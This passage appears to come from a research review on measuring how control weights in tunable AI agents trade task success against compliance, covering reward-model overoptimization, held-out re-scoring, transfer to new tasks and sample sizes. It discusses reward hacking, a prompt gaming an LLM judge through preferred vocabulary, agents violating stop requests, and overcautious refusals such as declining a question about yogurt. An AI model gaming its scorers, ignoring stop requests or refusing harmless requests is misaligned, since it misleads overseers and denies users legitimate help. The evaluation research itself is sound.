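| 0.8 | 5 | 5.00 | 0.98 | 1 |

The measured curve is monotone, with a rank correlation of 1, but the true curve isn't. At a weight of 0.8, true compliance is slightly lower than at 0.2 and the task score is a third as high, so both other settings dominate the strictest one. With the reference point at (0, 0), the measured hypervolume is 8.70 and the true hypervolume is 3.72. An operator who raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would see measured compliance nearly double while true compliance fell by more than a quarter.

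This illustration applies the formula beyond the case it describes, which is a policy that trains against a single scorer for longer and longer. A sweep instead compares settings of one policy that trained against two scorers. The extension is more plausible because Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. Pressure from a task scorer could still change α and β.

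The reversal also depends on the scorer's quality. If β is 0.4 instead of 0.5, true compliance rises monotonically, from 1.00 to 1.63 to 1.78. Under the same assumption about the proxy, the measured curve would be identical for both values of β.

### Unequal errors in the two scorers

A tradeoff curve usually has a different scorer on each axis, and how the curve is distorted depends on the kind of error each scorer makes. A constant error is the least serious. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy that adds the same amount to every score still ranks all outputs correctly. It shifts every point on the curve equally, which changes the hypervolume only if the reference point doesn't shift too.

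Random errors stretch the curve. Training favours outputs that score well partly by luck, so some of each measured gain isn't real. If true scores and errors are independent and follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that the real share of a gain is

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of error).

Suppose the compliance scorer's errors have the same variance as true compliance, while the task scorer's errors have a quarter of the variance of true task success. Then half of each measured change in compliance is real, compared with four fifths of each measured change in task success. A higher setting that appears to gain 1 unit of compliance and lose 0.8 units of task success really gains 0.5 and loses 0.64. The operator would think compliance rose more than task success fell, when it actually rose less. The points would still be in the right order, but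 the hypervolume, measured from the starting model, would be 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 times too large.

Random errors of this kind can't reverse the order of the points, because true reward still rises with the proxy. The order can change only if the errors grow as the policy's outputs become less like the scorers' training data, as in the illustration. Optimization pressure is also highest on the task scorer near a weight of 0 and on the compliance scorer near 1. The measured curve may therefore overstate both ends more than the middle. A hypervolume with a distant reference point depends mostly on the ends, so it would be especially inflated.

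The point at which a scorer fails can change when it is combined with another scorer, so a developer cannot simply find each point separately and apply it to the whole sweep. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a small dialogue model on two automatic scores, one for how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply and one for whether its intent matched. Maximising either score alone first raised and then lowered a separate evaluation score. They call the turning point for each score its proxy point. When they fitted a surface to all the runs, the best combination of the two scores differed from the two separate proxy points. They attribute this difference to correlation between the scores.

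A compliance score that is reliable at a control weight of 1 may therefore be misleading at 0.5, or vice versa. This evidence is limited, though, because no run reached the predicted best combination and the evaluation score was itself an average of automatic measures of text quality and variety.

### Re-scoring existing outputs

An evaluator can check a measured curve by rescoring the same policy outputs with different models. Since the outputs don't change, any difference between the curves comes from the scorers.

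The re-scoring by Lee and colleagues mentioned earlier covered harmlessness and helpfulness on two sets of prompts. MAESTRO stayed ahead, and Rewards-in-Context collapsed. They attribute the collapse to Rewards-in-Context being closely tied to the original scorers, because it trains on examples labelled with those scorers' values and learns to produce answers that match a requested value.

The check also exposed a problem that affected every method. At high weights on harmlessness, the models refused to answer innocuous questions in one of the sets, HH-RLHF, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness scorer rated these refusals well, but the held-out one rated them badly. Under the held-out scorers, the stricter half of every method's curve got worse on both harmlessness and helpfulness. This didn't happen on the other set, BeaverTails, whose prompts are harmful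 and call for a refusal.

This is the closest real counterpart to the illustration above, but the original scorer may not have been wrong. Refusing to discuss yogurt does no harm, so a high harmlessness score is defensible if harmlessness means only the absence of harm. The held-out scorer may reflect a broader definition that includes being somewhat useful. The developer of the software agent faces the same choice of definition when the agent asks permission for edits it is clearly allowed to make. Reading a few dozen of the outputs on which the scorers disagree most would show whether the disagreement comes from an error or from different definitions.

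A stronger model can also serve as the second scorer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) evaluated chat and summarising models with two judges: a large reward model trained on the same human preferences as the smaller reward models used in training, and PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. In the reinforcement learning runs, PaLM-2's preference for the trained models declined as they moved further from their starting point, which indicated overoptimization. The large reward model showed less of this decline, even though it had not been used to train the policies.

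Their experiments suggest why. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. They then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and had the others score its choice. Reward models from the same pretraining run overrated the chosen answer, while those from other runs gave it significantly lower scores. Larger reward models had the same problem. A scorer that wasn't used to optimize the policy can therefore still share many of the original scorer's mistakes.

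Wahi describes a simpler failure in a production system. A revised prompt raised the share of outputs that passed a judge's reasoning test from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. If a tunable agent described its actions more cautiously at a higher control weight, a judge that reads only the agent's explanations could likewise report a steep rise in compliance.

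This problem affects the image sweep by Golan and colleagues and Plaut's comparison of agents less, because both used evaluators that were not used in training. None of these studies had people re-score a whole tradeoff curve, which would be the most convincing check.

### When proxy errors do little harm

An imperfect scorer does not always produce a decline. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold scorer and the others as proxies. When the gold scorer was the model trained on clean labels, the gold score barely fell under best-of-N sampling. When it was a model trained on 15% flipped labels, the gold score clearly fell for nearly every proxy, even though the proxy-gold pairs in the two cases had similar accuracy.

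A proxy's accuracy on a test set therefore poorly predicts whether the curve will reverse. The result also suggests that a decline under a held-out scorer may be partly due to that scorer's errors. An evaluator who finds such a decline should check whether it also appears under another scorer before attributing the reversal to the policy.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, when a method applies a scorer at run time, stronger optimisation either raises true reward throughout, lowers it throughout, or has exactly one best level. If true compliance can only rise steadily or rise and then fall, an evaluator could concentrate on the top of the sweep, because a curve that is still rising there can't have fallen earlier. However, Wahi's summary of the same research includes a fourth case, in which true reward falls and then recovers,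 which this shortcut would miss. The theorem also concerns a single scorer, so a policy that trades off two could behave differently.

Some errors can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses simplified policies and identifies two kinds of error that usually make little difference. One is a wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average, since training rarely favours such outputs. The other is a wrong score for an output the policy almost never produces.

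In one example of a helpful reward-model error, one excellent answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and many bad ones have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer, training on the true rewards makes it concentrate on that answer and can leave it stuck there for a very long time. Training on a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 leads the policy directly to the excellent one.

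In experiments with four language models and 13 reward models, the correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the improvement in true reward was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Shang and colleagues also developed measures that ignore some harmless errors. These usually predicted the improvement better, but their correlations were also below 0.4.

An error that helps training can still distort a tradeoff curve. If the compliance scorer gives a moderately cautious run the same score as a reckless one, the measured curve understates compliance in the middle of the sweep. The policy may also learn to avoid moderate behaviour altogether, even though an operator at an intermediate setting wants that behaviour. Shang and colleagues' theory is about reaching the single best output quickly, but a tunable policy must also learn good compromises.

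### What the remedies do to the curve

The table applies four remedies to the earlier illustration. The figures again come from Gao and colleagues' formula, with the same invented values.

| True compliance at a weight of | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.98 |
| More robust scorer (β = 0.4) | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Cap on measured compliance at 2.7 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
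| Training stopped at 54% of its length | 0.71 | 1.18 | 1.36 |
| New scorer halfway through training | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.71 |

Combining several reward models in an ensemble can make the scorer more robust. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models with different random seeds and compared ways of combining their scores. Averaging the scores didn't always prevent overoptimization. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented it in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, these two methods only reduced it, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably more.

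Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data instead of a simulated gold scorer, were less optimistic. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles that shared one, but neither eliminated overoptimization. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Every reward model in the ensemble gave lists higher scores, so averaging couldn't remove the error.

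*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the general result that a policy trained against a growing ensemble of scorers converges to the one that suits their average, including any bias they share. Under the formula for random errors, if one scorer's errors vary as much as true compliance, half of a measured gain is real. Averaging five scorers with independent errors raises the real share to 83%. If each pair of scorers has errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging five raises it only to 62.5%, and adding more cannot raise it above 67%.

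Shared errors can affect the two ends of a curve in opposite ways. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote short ones that left out numbers. A tunable summariser with these two objectives might mostly adjust length, and its measured curve could still look orderly. Plotting simple properties such as length, refusals and permission requests against the setting would help detect this.

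Moskovitz and colleagues instead constrain each reward so that training doesn't push it past its proxy point. In the illustration, a cap on the compliance score replaces the reversal with a plateau, so going from 0.5 to 0.8 neither raises nor lowers compliance. But the method finds its own weights during training, so the control weight would need a different role, such as setting target scores below the proxy points. Finding those points also requires some access to the true reward. And if training simply stops rewarding a score once it reaches its target, optimising the other scores can still push it higher.

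Early stopping can also restore monotonicity, but a tunable policy has a single training run, so stopping it before the strictest setting overoptimizes leaves the milder settings undertrained. In the table, the milder settings lose 0.29 and 0.18 units of true compliance. Moskovitz and colleagues raise the related objection that different reward models stop being useful at different points, so no single stopping time suits them all.

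Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, without measurably improving the gold score. A stronger penalty could therefore make a curve measured with the proxy look better at a given distance than it really is. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Coste and colleagues did benefit from a small penalty, which suggests that the result doesn't hold everywhere.

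Training a new scorer on the policy's latest outputs gives the largest improvement in the table. If a developer does this at regular intervals, splitting training into *k* rounds of equal distance, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra β*d* log *k* of true reward. This assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, which fits the diminishing gains that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports from repeated retraining. New labels would have to cover the whole range of settings, or the scorer would improve only where the developer collected them.

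A held-out scorer can reveal a reversal before an operator relies on the curve, though it doesn't improve the policy. It works best if it comes from a different pretraining run and was trained on different preference data. For an agent, it should judge the log of actions as well as the agent's own account. The evaluator should plot the scores from the training scorer and the held-out scorer against the setting, with the starting model at 0 on each. The two scales may still differ, so the size of the gap between the scores means little, but a person should read the outputs at any setting where one score rises and the other falls. If the developer uses the held-out score to choose between versions of the policy, that scorer becomes part of the training process, and the final evaluation needs a different one.

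## Whether the settings keep their meaning on new tasks and environments

A tradeoff curve describes only the tasks in the sweep. When operators use the agent for other work, a higher control weight may have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect. Few experiments test this directly. The closest ones suggest that policies lose much of their quality when the environment changes, and that cautious behaviour carries over less well than ordinary skill.

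What should carry over to a new task depends on the kind of setting. A limit of 5 violations per 100 runs should hold on every task, because it is an absolute number. If a control weight is an exchange rate between task performance and compliance, only the direction of its effect should stay the same. The same weight can rightly produce 95 compliant runs out of 100 on tasks where compliance reduces performance only slightly, and 70 on tasks where it reduces performance a lot.

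### Three tests of transfer

An evaluator can try new settings on familiar tasks, familiar settings on new tasks, or new settings on new tasks.

Published work best covers new settings on familiar tasks. Yao and colleagues tested cost limits between and beyond those used in training, and He and colleagues tried four random sets of weights. To run such a test, an evaluator must know which settings the policy actually trained on, and the developer's list can be misleading. Some algorithms use hindsight relabelling, which replaces the weights requested during an episode with weights that match what the agent achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a hopping robot that falls within a few dozen steps. Whatever weights the developer requested in that episode, relabelling replaces them with the one narrow tradeoff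 the robot achieved. A developer can therefore request weights across the whole range while the policy trains on only a small part of it, so an evaluator should ask for the weights after relabelling.

Only one benchmark with adjustable weights and one set of experiments without them cover familiar settings on new tasks. No published study appears to test new settings on new tasks. Yet an operator may need that combination when an agent has just mishandled an unfamiliar task and the operator responds with a stricter setting than anyone has used before.

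### How a change in the task mix reverses a curve

Changing the mix of familiar tasks can reverse a setting's effect. Suppose the software agent receives stop requests during routine tasks and during tasks it has nearly finished. A higher control weight makes it stop more reliably on routine tasks, but on nearly finished ones it makes the agent tidy up the repository before stopping, which counts as a violation. The table gives invented violation rates for this example.

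| | Lower weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 10% | 4% |
| Nearly finished tasks | 5% | 8% |
| Mix of 80% routine, 20% nearly finished | 9% | 4.8% |
| Mix of 20% routine, 80% nearly finished | 6% | 7.2% |

A developer who tests on the first mix finds that the higher weight nearly halves violations, but an operator who runs the same agent on the second mix gets more violations at that weight. If *p* is the share of routine tasks, raising the weight changes the overall violation rate by 3 − 9*p* percentage points, so it increases violations whenever fewer than a third of the tasks are routine.

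The monotonicity proof covers only total violations on the training mix, so violations could still rise on one kind of task. They couldn't rise on either kind if the agent could recognise each and choose its behaviour on each independently, because the best policy for the mix would then also be the best policy for each kind. But a real agent may carry the same habits into both kinds of task, or may have trained too little on the rarer one.

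Training error matters more for rare tasks. If the policy's score on the whole mix falls short of the best by ε, its score on a kind of task with share *p* can fall short by as much as ε/*p*. The earlier bound on the rise in violations, for that kind of task, becomes

(ε + ε′) / (*p* × (λ′ − λ)).

If the errors are 0.02 and the penalties differ by 1, the bound is 0.04 per task over the whole training mix, but 0.8 per task for a kind of task that makes up 5% of the mix.

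Results often differ between kinds of task, as the failure rates in ShutdownMod show. In the re-scoring by Lee and colleagues, the stricter half of the curve got worse on one set of prompts but not on the other, which is close to a real reversal. But each set also had its own training prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mix.

Deployment logs can also show a false reversal when operators use different settings for different kinds of task. Suppose a higher weight cuts violations from 10% to 8% on routine tasks and from 30% to 25% on nearly finished ones. If 80% of the runs at the lower weight are routine tasks and 80% of the runs at the higher weight are nearly finished ones, the logs show 14% violations at the lower weight and 21.6% at the higher one. An evaluator should compare settings within each kind of task before combining the results.

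### A benchmark with changing environments

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built six simulated domains whose physics or layout can change. They used each algorithm to train a generalist on randomly drawn environments, with a new one after every episode. For comparison, they trained specialists in single environments and pooled the specialists' undominated results to approximate the best front for each environment.

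Their main score is the normalized hypervolume generalization ratio. For one environment,

ratio = normalized hypervolume of the generalist's results / normalized hypervolume of the best front.

Both hypervolumes use a reference point of 0 and min–max normalization with bounds from the best front. A ratio of 1 means the generalist matches the best front's hypervolume in that environment. Dividing by the best front's hypervolume accounts for some environments offering better compromises than others.

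Teoh and colleagues tested eight algorithms with five training seeds each. Not every algorithm suits every domain, so between three and seven ran in each. The table gives the hypervolume ratio of the best algorithm, averaged over the middle half of its runs. The last column gives the same algorithm's mean score on a second ratio that uses expected utility instead of hypervolume.

| Domain | What changes | Hypervolume ratio | Expected-utility ratio |
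|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Gravity, wind, engine power, starting point | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Hopping robot | Body masses, joint damping, friction | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid robot | Body masses, joint damping | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Lava grid | Positions of lava and goals, value of each goal | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Running cheetah robot | Body masses, friction | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Super Mario Bros | Game stage | 0.07 | 0.47 |

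No algorithm came close to 1 in any domain, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the score used. In Super Mario, the best algorithm's plain mean is only 0.12 by hypervolume, yet it reaches nearly half of the best expected utility. A result that falls to the front's minimum on any single objective adds nothing to hypervolume, but its other objectives still count toward expected utility.

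Most of the test environments aren't strictly new. For the robots and the lander, the test values generally lie at the edges of the ranges used in training. The eight hand-made lava grids are effectively new, since random placement would almost never produce them. Teoh and colleagues deliberately withheld only one environment, Super Mario stage 3-3, which looks like a combination of three stages the agents had trained on. The ratio there was close to zero for every algorithm. They conclude that the agents had probably memorised sequences for particular stages. That is plausible, but the agents did so poorly on familiar stages that they had little skill to transfer.

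One likely cause of the poor results is the archive that many of these algorithms keep of the best policies found so far. When environments differ in difficulty, a policy that earns 50 in an easy environment can displace one that earns 20 in a hard environment, even if 20 is the best possible there. The archive then fills with policies for easy environments. A tunable software agent with such an archive might have good compromises for simple repositories and none for complicated ones.

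The hopping robot is also evidence that a fixed weight can change its practical meaning. Teoh and colleagues searched for the weights that gave one algorithm its highest score on the robot's standard reward, which mainly favours moving forward. On normal ground, the best weights favoured speed. On a slippery floor, they balanced speed against keeping the body upright, and in the hardest environment they emphasised staying upright and saving energy. Teoh and colleagues present this as an advantage of adjustable policies, and several of these policies beat an agent trained directly on the standard reward. But that comparison used the best result in each environment, chosen after measurement. An operator who found a good weight on normal ground and kept it on the slippery floor would have got a worse result, and would have needed another sweep to find the better weight.

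The ratio is harder to apply to language models because it is impractical to train a specialist for every problem. Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, where a model designs circuits to balance power, delay and area. For each design problem, they pool the results from all models and trials and use the undominated ones as a substitute for the best front. The same could be done for a software agent's tasks, but the score would then depend on which models were included, and a bad agent would get a high ratio on a task that all of them did badly.

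### What the generalization ratio misses

The ratio, like hypervolume, does not depend on which setting produced each result. Suppose the best front on a new kind of task is (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.6), (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.9), where the first number is the share of tasks finished and the second is the share of compliant runs. The table compares three agents at rising control weights.

| Agent | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Ratio |
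|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its setting | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.79 |
| Reverses its setting | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.79 |
| Ignores its setting | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.83 |

An agent loses nothing on this score if its control worked in training but has the opposite effect on the new tasks, and an agent with no working control scores best.

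The normalization also drops the strict end of the curve from the ratio. With two objectives, the most compliant result on the front has the lowest task score. The normalization sets that score to 0, so the result's rectangle has no area. The agent that follows its setting could lose the result (0.2, 0.8) and still have a ratio of 0.79. An operator working near a production database would notice the loss immediately.

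The expected-utility ratio doesn't use the labels either. It would help to use the mean inner product instead, and to add the baseline that de las Heras Molins and colleagues used, an agent that trains on changing weights but can't see them. If that agent gets the same ratio as the tunable policy in a new environment, the ratio is no evidence that the control still works there.

Teoh and colleagues examined individual settings in one lava grid by recording which squares two agents visited under three weightings of the penalties for touching lava and for taking time. A specialist followed the best route each time, while the generalist wandered at random and crossed the goals only by chance. This generalist used the best algorithm in the domain, which had a ratio of 0.37, so an algorithm can have a moderate ratio even when the agent's behaviour barely reflects the setting. This is only one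 grid, but plots of visited squares are more informative than the ratio about how well the settings control behaviour.

### Why safe behaviour may transfer worse than skill

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* argues that the right cautious behaviour is more sensitive to the task description than the right ordinary behaviour is. For the software agent, replacing "test database" with "production database" in a request hardly changes the commands needed, but it can change whether the agent should ask before running them.

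The paper measures this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the correct behaviour per unit of change in the task:

sensitivity = largest value of (difference between the two correct behaviours) / (difference between the two tasks), over all pairs of tasks.

A learner has to guess the correct behaviour on tasks between those it has seen. Nearby examples are a good guide if the sensitivity is low, but if it is high, the correct behaviour can change a lot between two examples, and the guess can be badly wrong even if the learner copied both perfectly.

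The proof covers a simple control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and a disturbance. The task specifies how costly each deviation from zero is. An ordinary controller maximises the expected reward, and a safe one maximises the reward under the worst disturbance within a fixed budget. Under some technical conditions,

safe sensitivity ≥ *a*³ / (*A* × (2 + 4*B*²*R*)) × ordinary sensitivity.

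- *A* measures how strongly one state carries over into the next.
- *B* measures how strongly actions affect the state.
- *R* is larger when actions are cheaper.
- *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the directions in which these effects are strongest coincide.

The factor can be arbitrarily large when *A* is small. A system that settles quickly by itself needs little control, so the ordinary controller hardly changes with the task. But the factor can be below 1, and then the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is more sensitive. With *a* = 0.9, *B* = 0.5 and *R* = 1, the factor is about 4.9 for *A* = 0.05 but only 0.8 for *A* = 0.3. In simulations, the estimated sensitivity was consistently higher for the safe controller, including in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

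In the experiments, neural networks learned to imitate either a safe teacher or an ordinary one, and were then compared on training tasks and unseen ones. In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter flew to target positions, with 30 targets for training and 10 for testing. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another withstood gusts with a force of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight. In the customer-management experiment, the small language model trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on 6 new ones. Its safe teacher followed seven rules, such as warning the user before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits.

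| Experiment | Teacher | Error, familiar tasks | Error, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 0.02% | 40% |
| Linear control | Ordinary | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | Safe (forbidden cubes) | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Safe (gusts) | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer management | Ordinary | 15.8% | 16.9% |

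For customer management, the error is the share of actions that differ from the teacher's. For the others, it is the squared difference from the teacher's action divided by the squared size of that action, so an error of 1.4% means a typical difference of about 12% of the action's size, compared with 5% for the ordinary teacher.

In each experiment, the networks copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks but copied the safe one much less well on unseen tasks. These figures don't measure violations, though, since a quadcopter can deviate from its teacher and still avoid every forbidden cube.

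The customer-management result is also weakened by its scoring, which counted an action as correct only if it matched the teacher's text exactly. A proper warning in different words counted as an error. The safe teacher wrote more messages to the user, and the student had seen their wording only for familiar tasks, so some of the extra error could come from wording. The student also never saw the seven rules and had to infer them from examples. An operator would normally state the rules in the prompt, which might make them easier to apply to a new task. Rerunning the test with the rules in the prompt, and counting broken rules instead of exact matches, would show how much of the gap remains.

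### What this could mean for intermediate settings

None of these experiments varied a control weight, so we can only infer from them how intermediate settings would behave. The simplest guess is that transfer error grows steadily with the weight, from an ordinary agent's error at 0 to a safe agent's at 1. The curve would then flatten on new tasks, because the strictest settings would lose the most compliance. A developer who measured 97 compliant runs at the strictest setting might see 80 in deployment, with little change at the most lenient setting.

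It is also possible that the middle settings transfer worst. Suppose the software agent must decide whether to ask permission before each risky command. At 0 it never needs to ask, and at 1, where delay doesn't matter, it can always ask. Both rules work unchanged on any task. At 0.5 it should ask only when the risk outweighs the delay, so it has to judge the risk of each new task. Say risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the agent should ask when the risk is above 0.5. If its estimates on new tasks are off by up to 0.1, it could decide wrongly when the true risk is between 0.4 and 0.6. Up to 20% of its decisions could then be wrong at this setting and none at 0 or 1, so testing only the two extremes would miss the errors.

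Which guess is right probably depends on how complicated the strictest behaviour is. Always asking permission is simple, but the safe teachers in the experiments had to follow routes around obstacles or apply seven different rules. Repeating the quadcopter experiment with several weights on avoiding the cubes would be an easy way to find out.

### Using the control with new objectives

There is also some contrary evidence. Lee and colleagues tested whether MAESTRO could trade off a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on. They took a model trained on harmlessness against helpfulness and changed only the text before the user's request, so that it asked for percentages of humour and helpfulness. They also ran the test in reverse and on two sets of prompts.

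The transferred model covered most of a tradeoff curve for the new pair. The starting model, given the same text but not trained on preference weights, barely changed its answers, and its results covered a range only a fourth to a fifth as wide. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learned to follow stated preferences, not just to handle particular objectives. This is encouraging for a control that operators set in words, because a language model already encodes some of the meaning of a word like "humour". The wording around the percentages also matters, since removing the sentences that describe each objective shortened the curve at its ends in a separate test.

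However, helpfulness conflicts with the other objective in both pairs. The humour scorer gives higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long explanations, while the helpfulness scorer gives higher scores to detailed ones. A model that had learned only to give shorter, less detailed answers as the weight on helpfulness fell could therefore trace part of the new curve without having learned anything about humour. Testing the model on harmlessness against humour would help rule this out. The existing test also measures how far the results spread, not whether they came in the right order, and it uses the same datasets, so it isn't evidence about new tasks. For the software agent, the equivalent test would check whether it follows a weight on a new rule, such as limiting network access, in repositories like those it was trained on.

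### Crossing settings with environments

A direct test would run every setting in every environment and calculate the effect of the setting separately in each. For the software agent, an environment could be a kind of task, and at least two kinds should be absent from training. If *y* is the number of compliant runs at weight *w*, the usual straight-line fit gives

slope = sum of (*w* − mean *w*)(*y* − mean *y*) / sum of (*w* − mean *w*)².

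The invented results below give compliant runs out of 100 and the slope per 0.1 of control weight.

| Environment | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Slope | Largest reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing (familiar) | 70 | 78 | 86 | 94 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Database changes (familiar) | 62 | 70 | 78 | 88 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Command-line scripts (new) | 66 | 70 | 74 | 76 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Customer records (new) | 74 | 75 | 73 | 70 | −0.7 | 5 |
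| Average | 68 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 2.3 | 0 |

The average curve rises at every step, so publishing it alone would hide that the control works at less than half strength on scripts and slightly backwards on customer records.

Operators can also use the separate slopes to predict the effect on their own mix of tasks, by averaging the slopes in proportion to each task's share of the work. If bug fixing and customer records each make up half the work, raising the weight by 0.1 adds about 1.7 compliant runs per 100. If customer records make up more than about 85% of the work, raising the weight reduces compliance.

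The slope can be flat even when the control works. An agent that already complies in 99 of 100 runs can barely improve, and some tasks may offer no useful compromise between finishing and complying. As on familiar tasks, training a specialist at each end of the scale would help distinguish these cases from a failed control. The evaluator should also record how many tasks the agent finishes, because an agent that gives up on unfamiliar tasks at high weights would still show a steep rise in compliance.

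To test new settings on new tasks, the developer has to withhold a range of weights and a group of environments from the same training run. Suppose the agent complies in 94 runs when both the setting and the task are familiar, 91 when only the setting is new, and 80 when only the task is new. If the two losses add up, it should comply in about 77 when both are new. If it complies in only 60, it handles each change tolerably alone but not both together, and separate tests of settings and tasks would have missed this.

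## How much testing is needed to show that the curve is monotone

In the software agent's first sweep, compliant runs fell from 75 to 70 out of 100 when the control weight rose from 0.25 to 0.5. If the true compliance rate were the same at both settings, a fall at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 75% to 70%, the evaluator would need about 1,250 runs at each setting.

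### Where the variation comes from

A measured compliance rate can be off because the agent's outputs are partly random, because the test contains only some of the possible tasks, because another training seed would have produced a different model, or because the scorer makes mistakes. Leaving scorers aside, suppose a developer trains *S* models from different seeds and runs each one *K* times on the same *T* tasks. The variance of the average result is then roughly

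seed variance/*S* + task variance/*T* + run variance/(*S* × *T* × *K*).

The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the random error, in percentage points. The example agent complies in 80% of runs, and its invented variances, in squared percentage points, are 16 for seeds, 900 for tasks and 700 for repeated runs.

| Test | Claim about this one model | Claim about the training method |
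|---|---|---|
| 1 seed, 500 tasks, 1 run each | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 seed, 50 tasks, 10 runs each | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 1 seed, 5,000 tasks, 1 run each | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 seeds, 500 tasks, 1 run each | – | 2.3 |

An operator with one trained agent can ignore training seeds and should spend the budget mostly on different tasks. A researcher who claims that a training method produces monotone control needs more seeds, because even 5,000 tasks barely reduce the error from using only one seed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that a training seed shifts the results on many questions at once, so its effect doesn't average out over questions. The effect also varies by benchmark. On one, models that differed only in their seed were significantly different more often than chance would predict, and on another less often.

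If a developer trains five models and none has a large reversal, the share of seeds that produce a model without one could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. To show that the share is at least 90%, the developer would need to train 29 models and find no large reversal in any of them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained 30 copies of each agent, so testing all 30 could have supported such a claim.

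Seeds also affect how good the results are. Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca (2011), in *The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators*, describe the attainment function, which is the probability that an independent run reaches a given goal, such as 80 finished tasks with 75 compliant runs. They show that average hypervolume is the total of this probability over all goals better than the reference point. Two methods can therefore have the same average even if one reaches the operator's goal with every seed and the other with only half.

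### Rare violations

To compare violation rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at two settings, the number of independent runs needed at each setting is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Using 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and using 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For rates of 1% and 2%, *n* is about 2,300. For 10% and 20%, it is only about 200, although the higher rate is again twice the lower one. A sweep of 100 runs per setting can therefore reveal large failures but is almost useless for detecting rare ones. Even if an agent commits no violations in 100 runs, its true rate could be as high as 3%.

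Scorer errors increase the number of runs needed. Suppose a scorer catches 90% of violations but also flags 2% of compliant runs. True rates of 1% and 2% then appear as 2.9% and 3.8%, and telling them apart takes about 6,500 runs per setting. A command log that records violations exactly would reduce that number by almost two thirds.

Detecting small differences in coding agents' task success takes a similar number of runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran agents repeatedly on 500 programming tasks. Detecting a two-point gain took about 9 runs of the whole set, and a one-point gain about 36.

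### Repeated runs of the same task

The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. In ShutdownMod, for example, each model's 3,000 tests on bug fixing came from only 50 tasks. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

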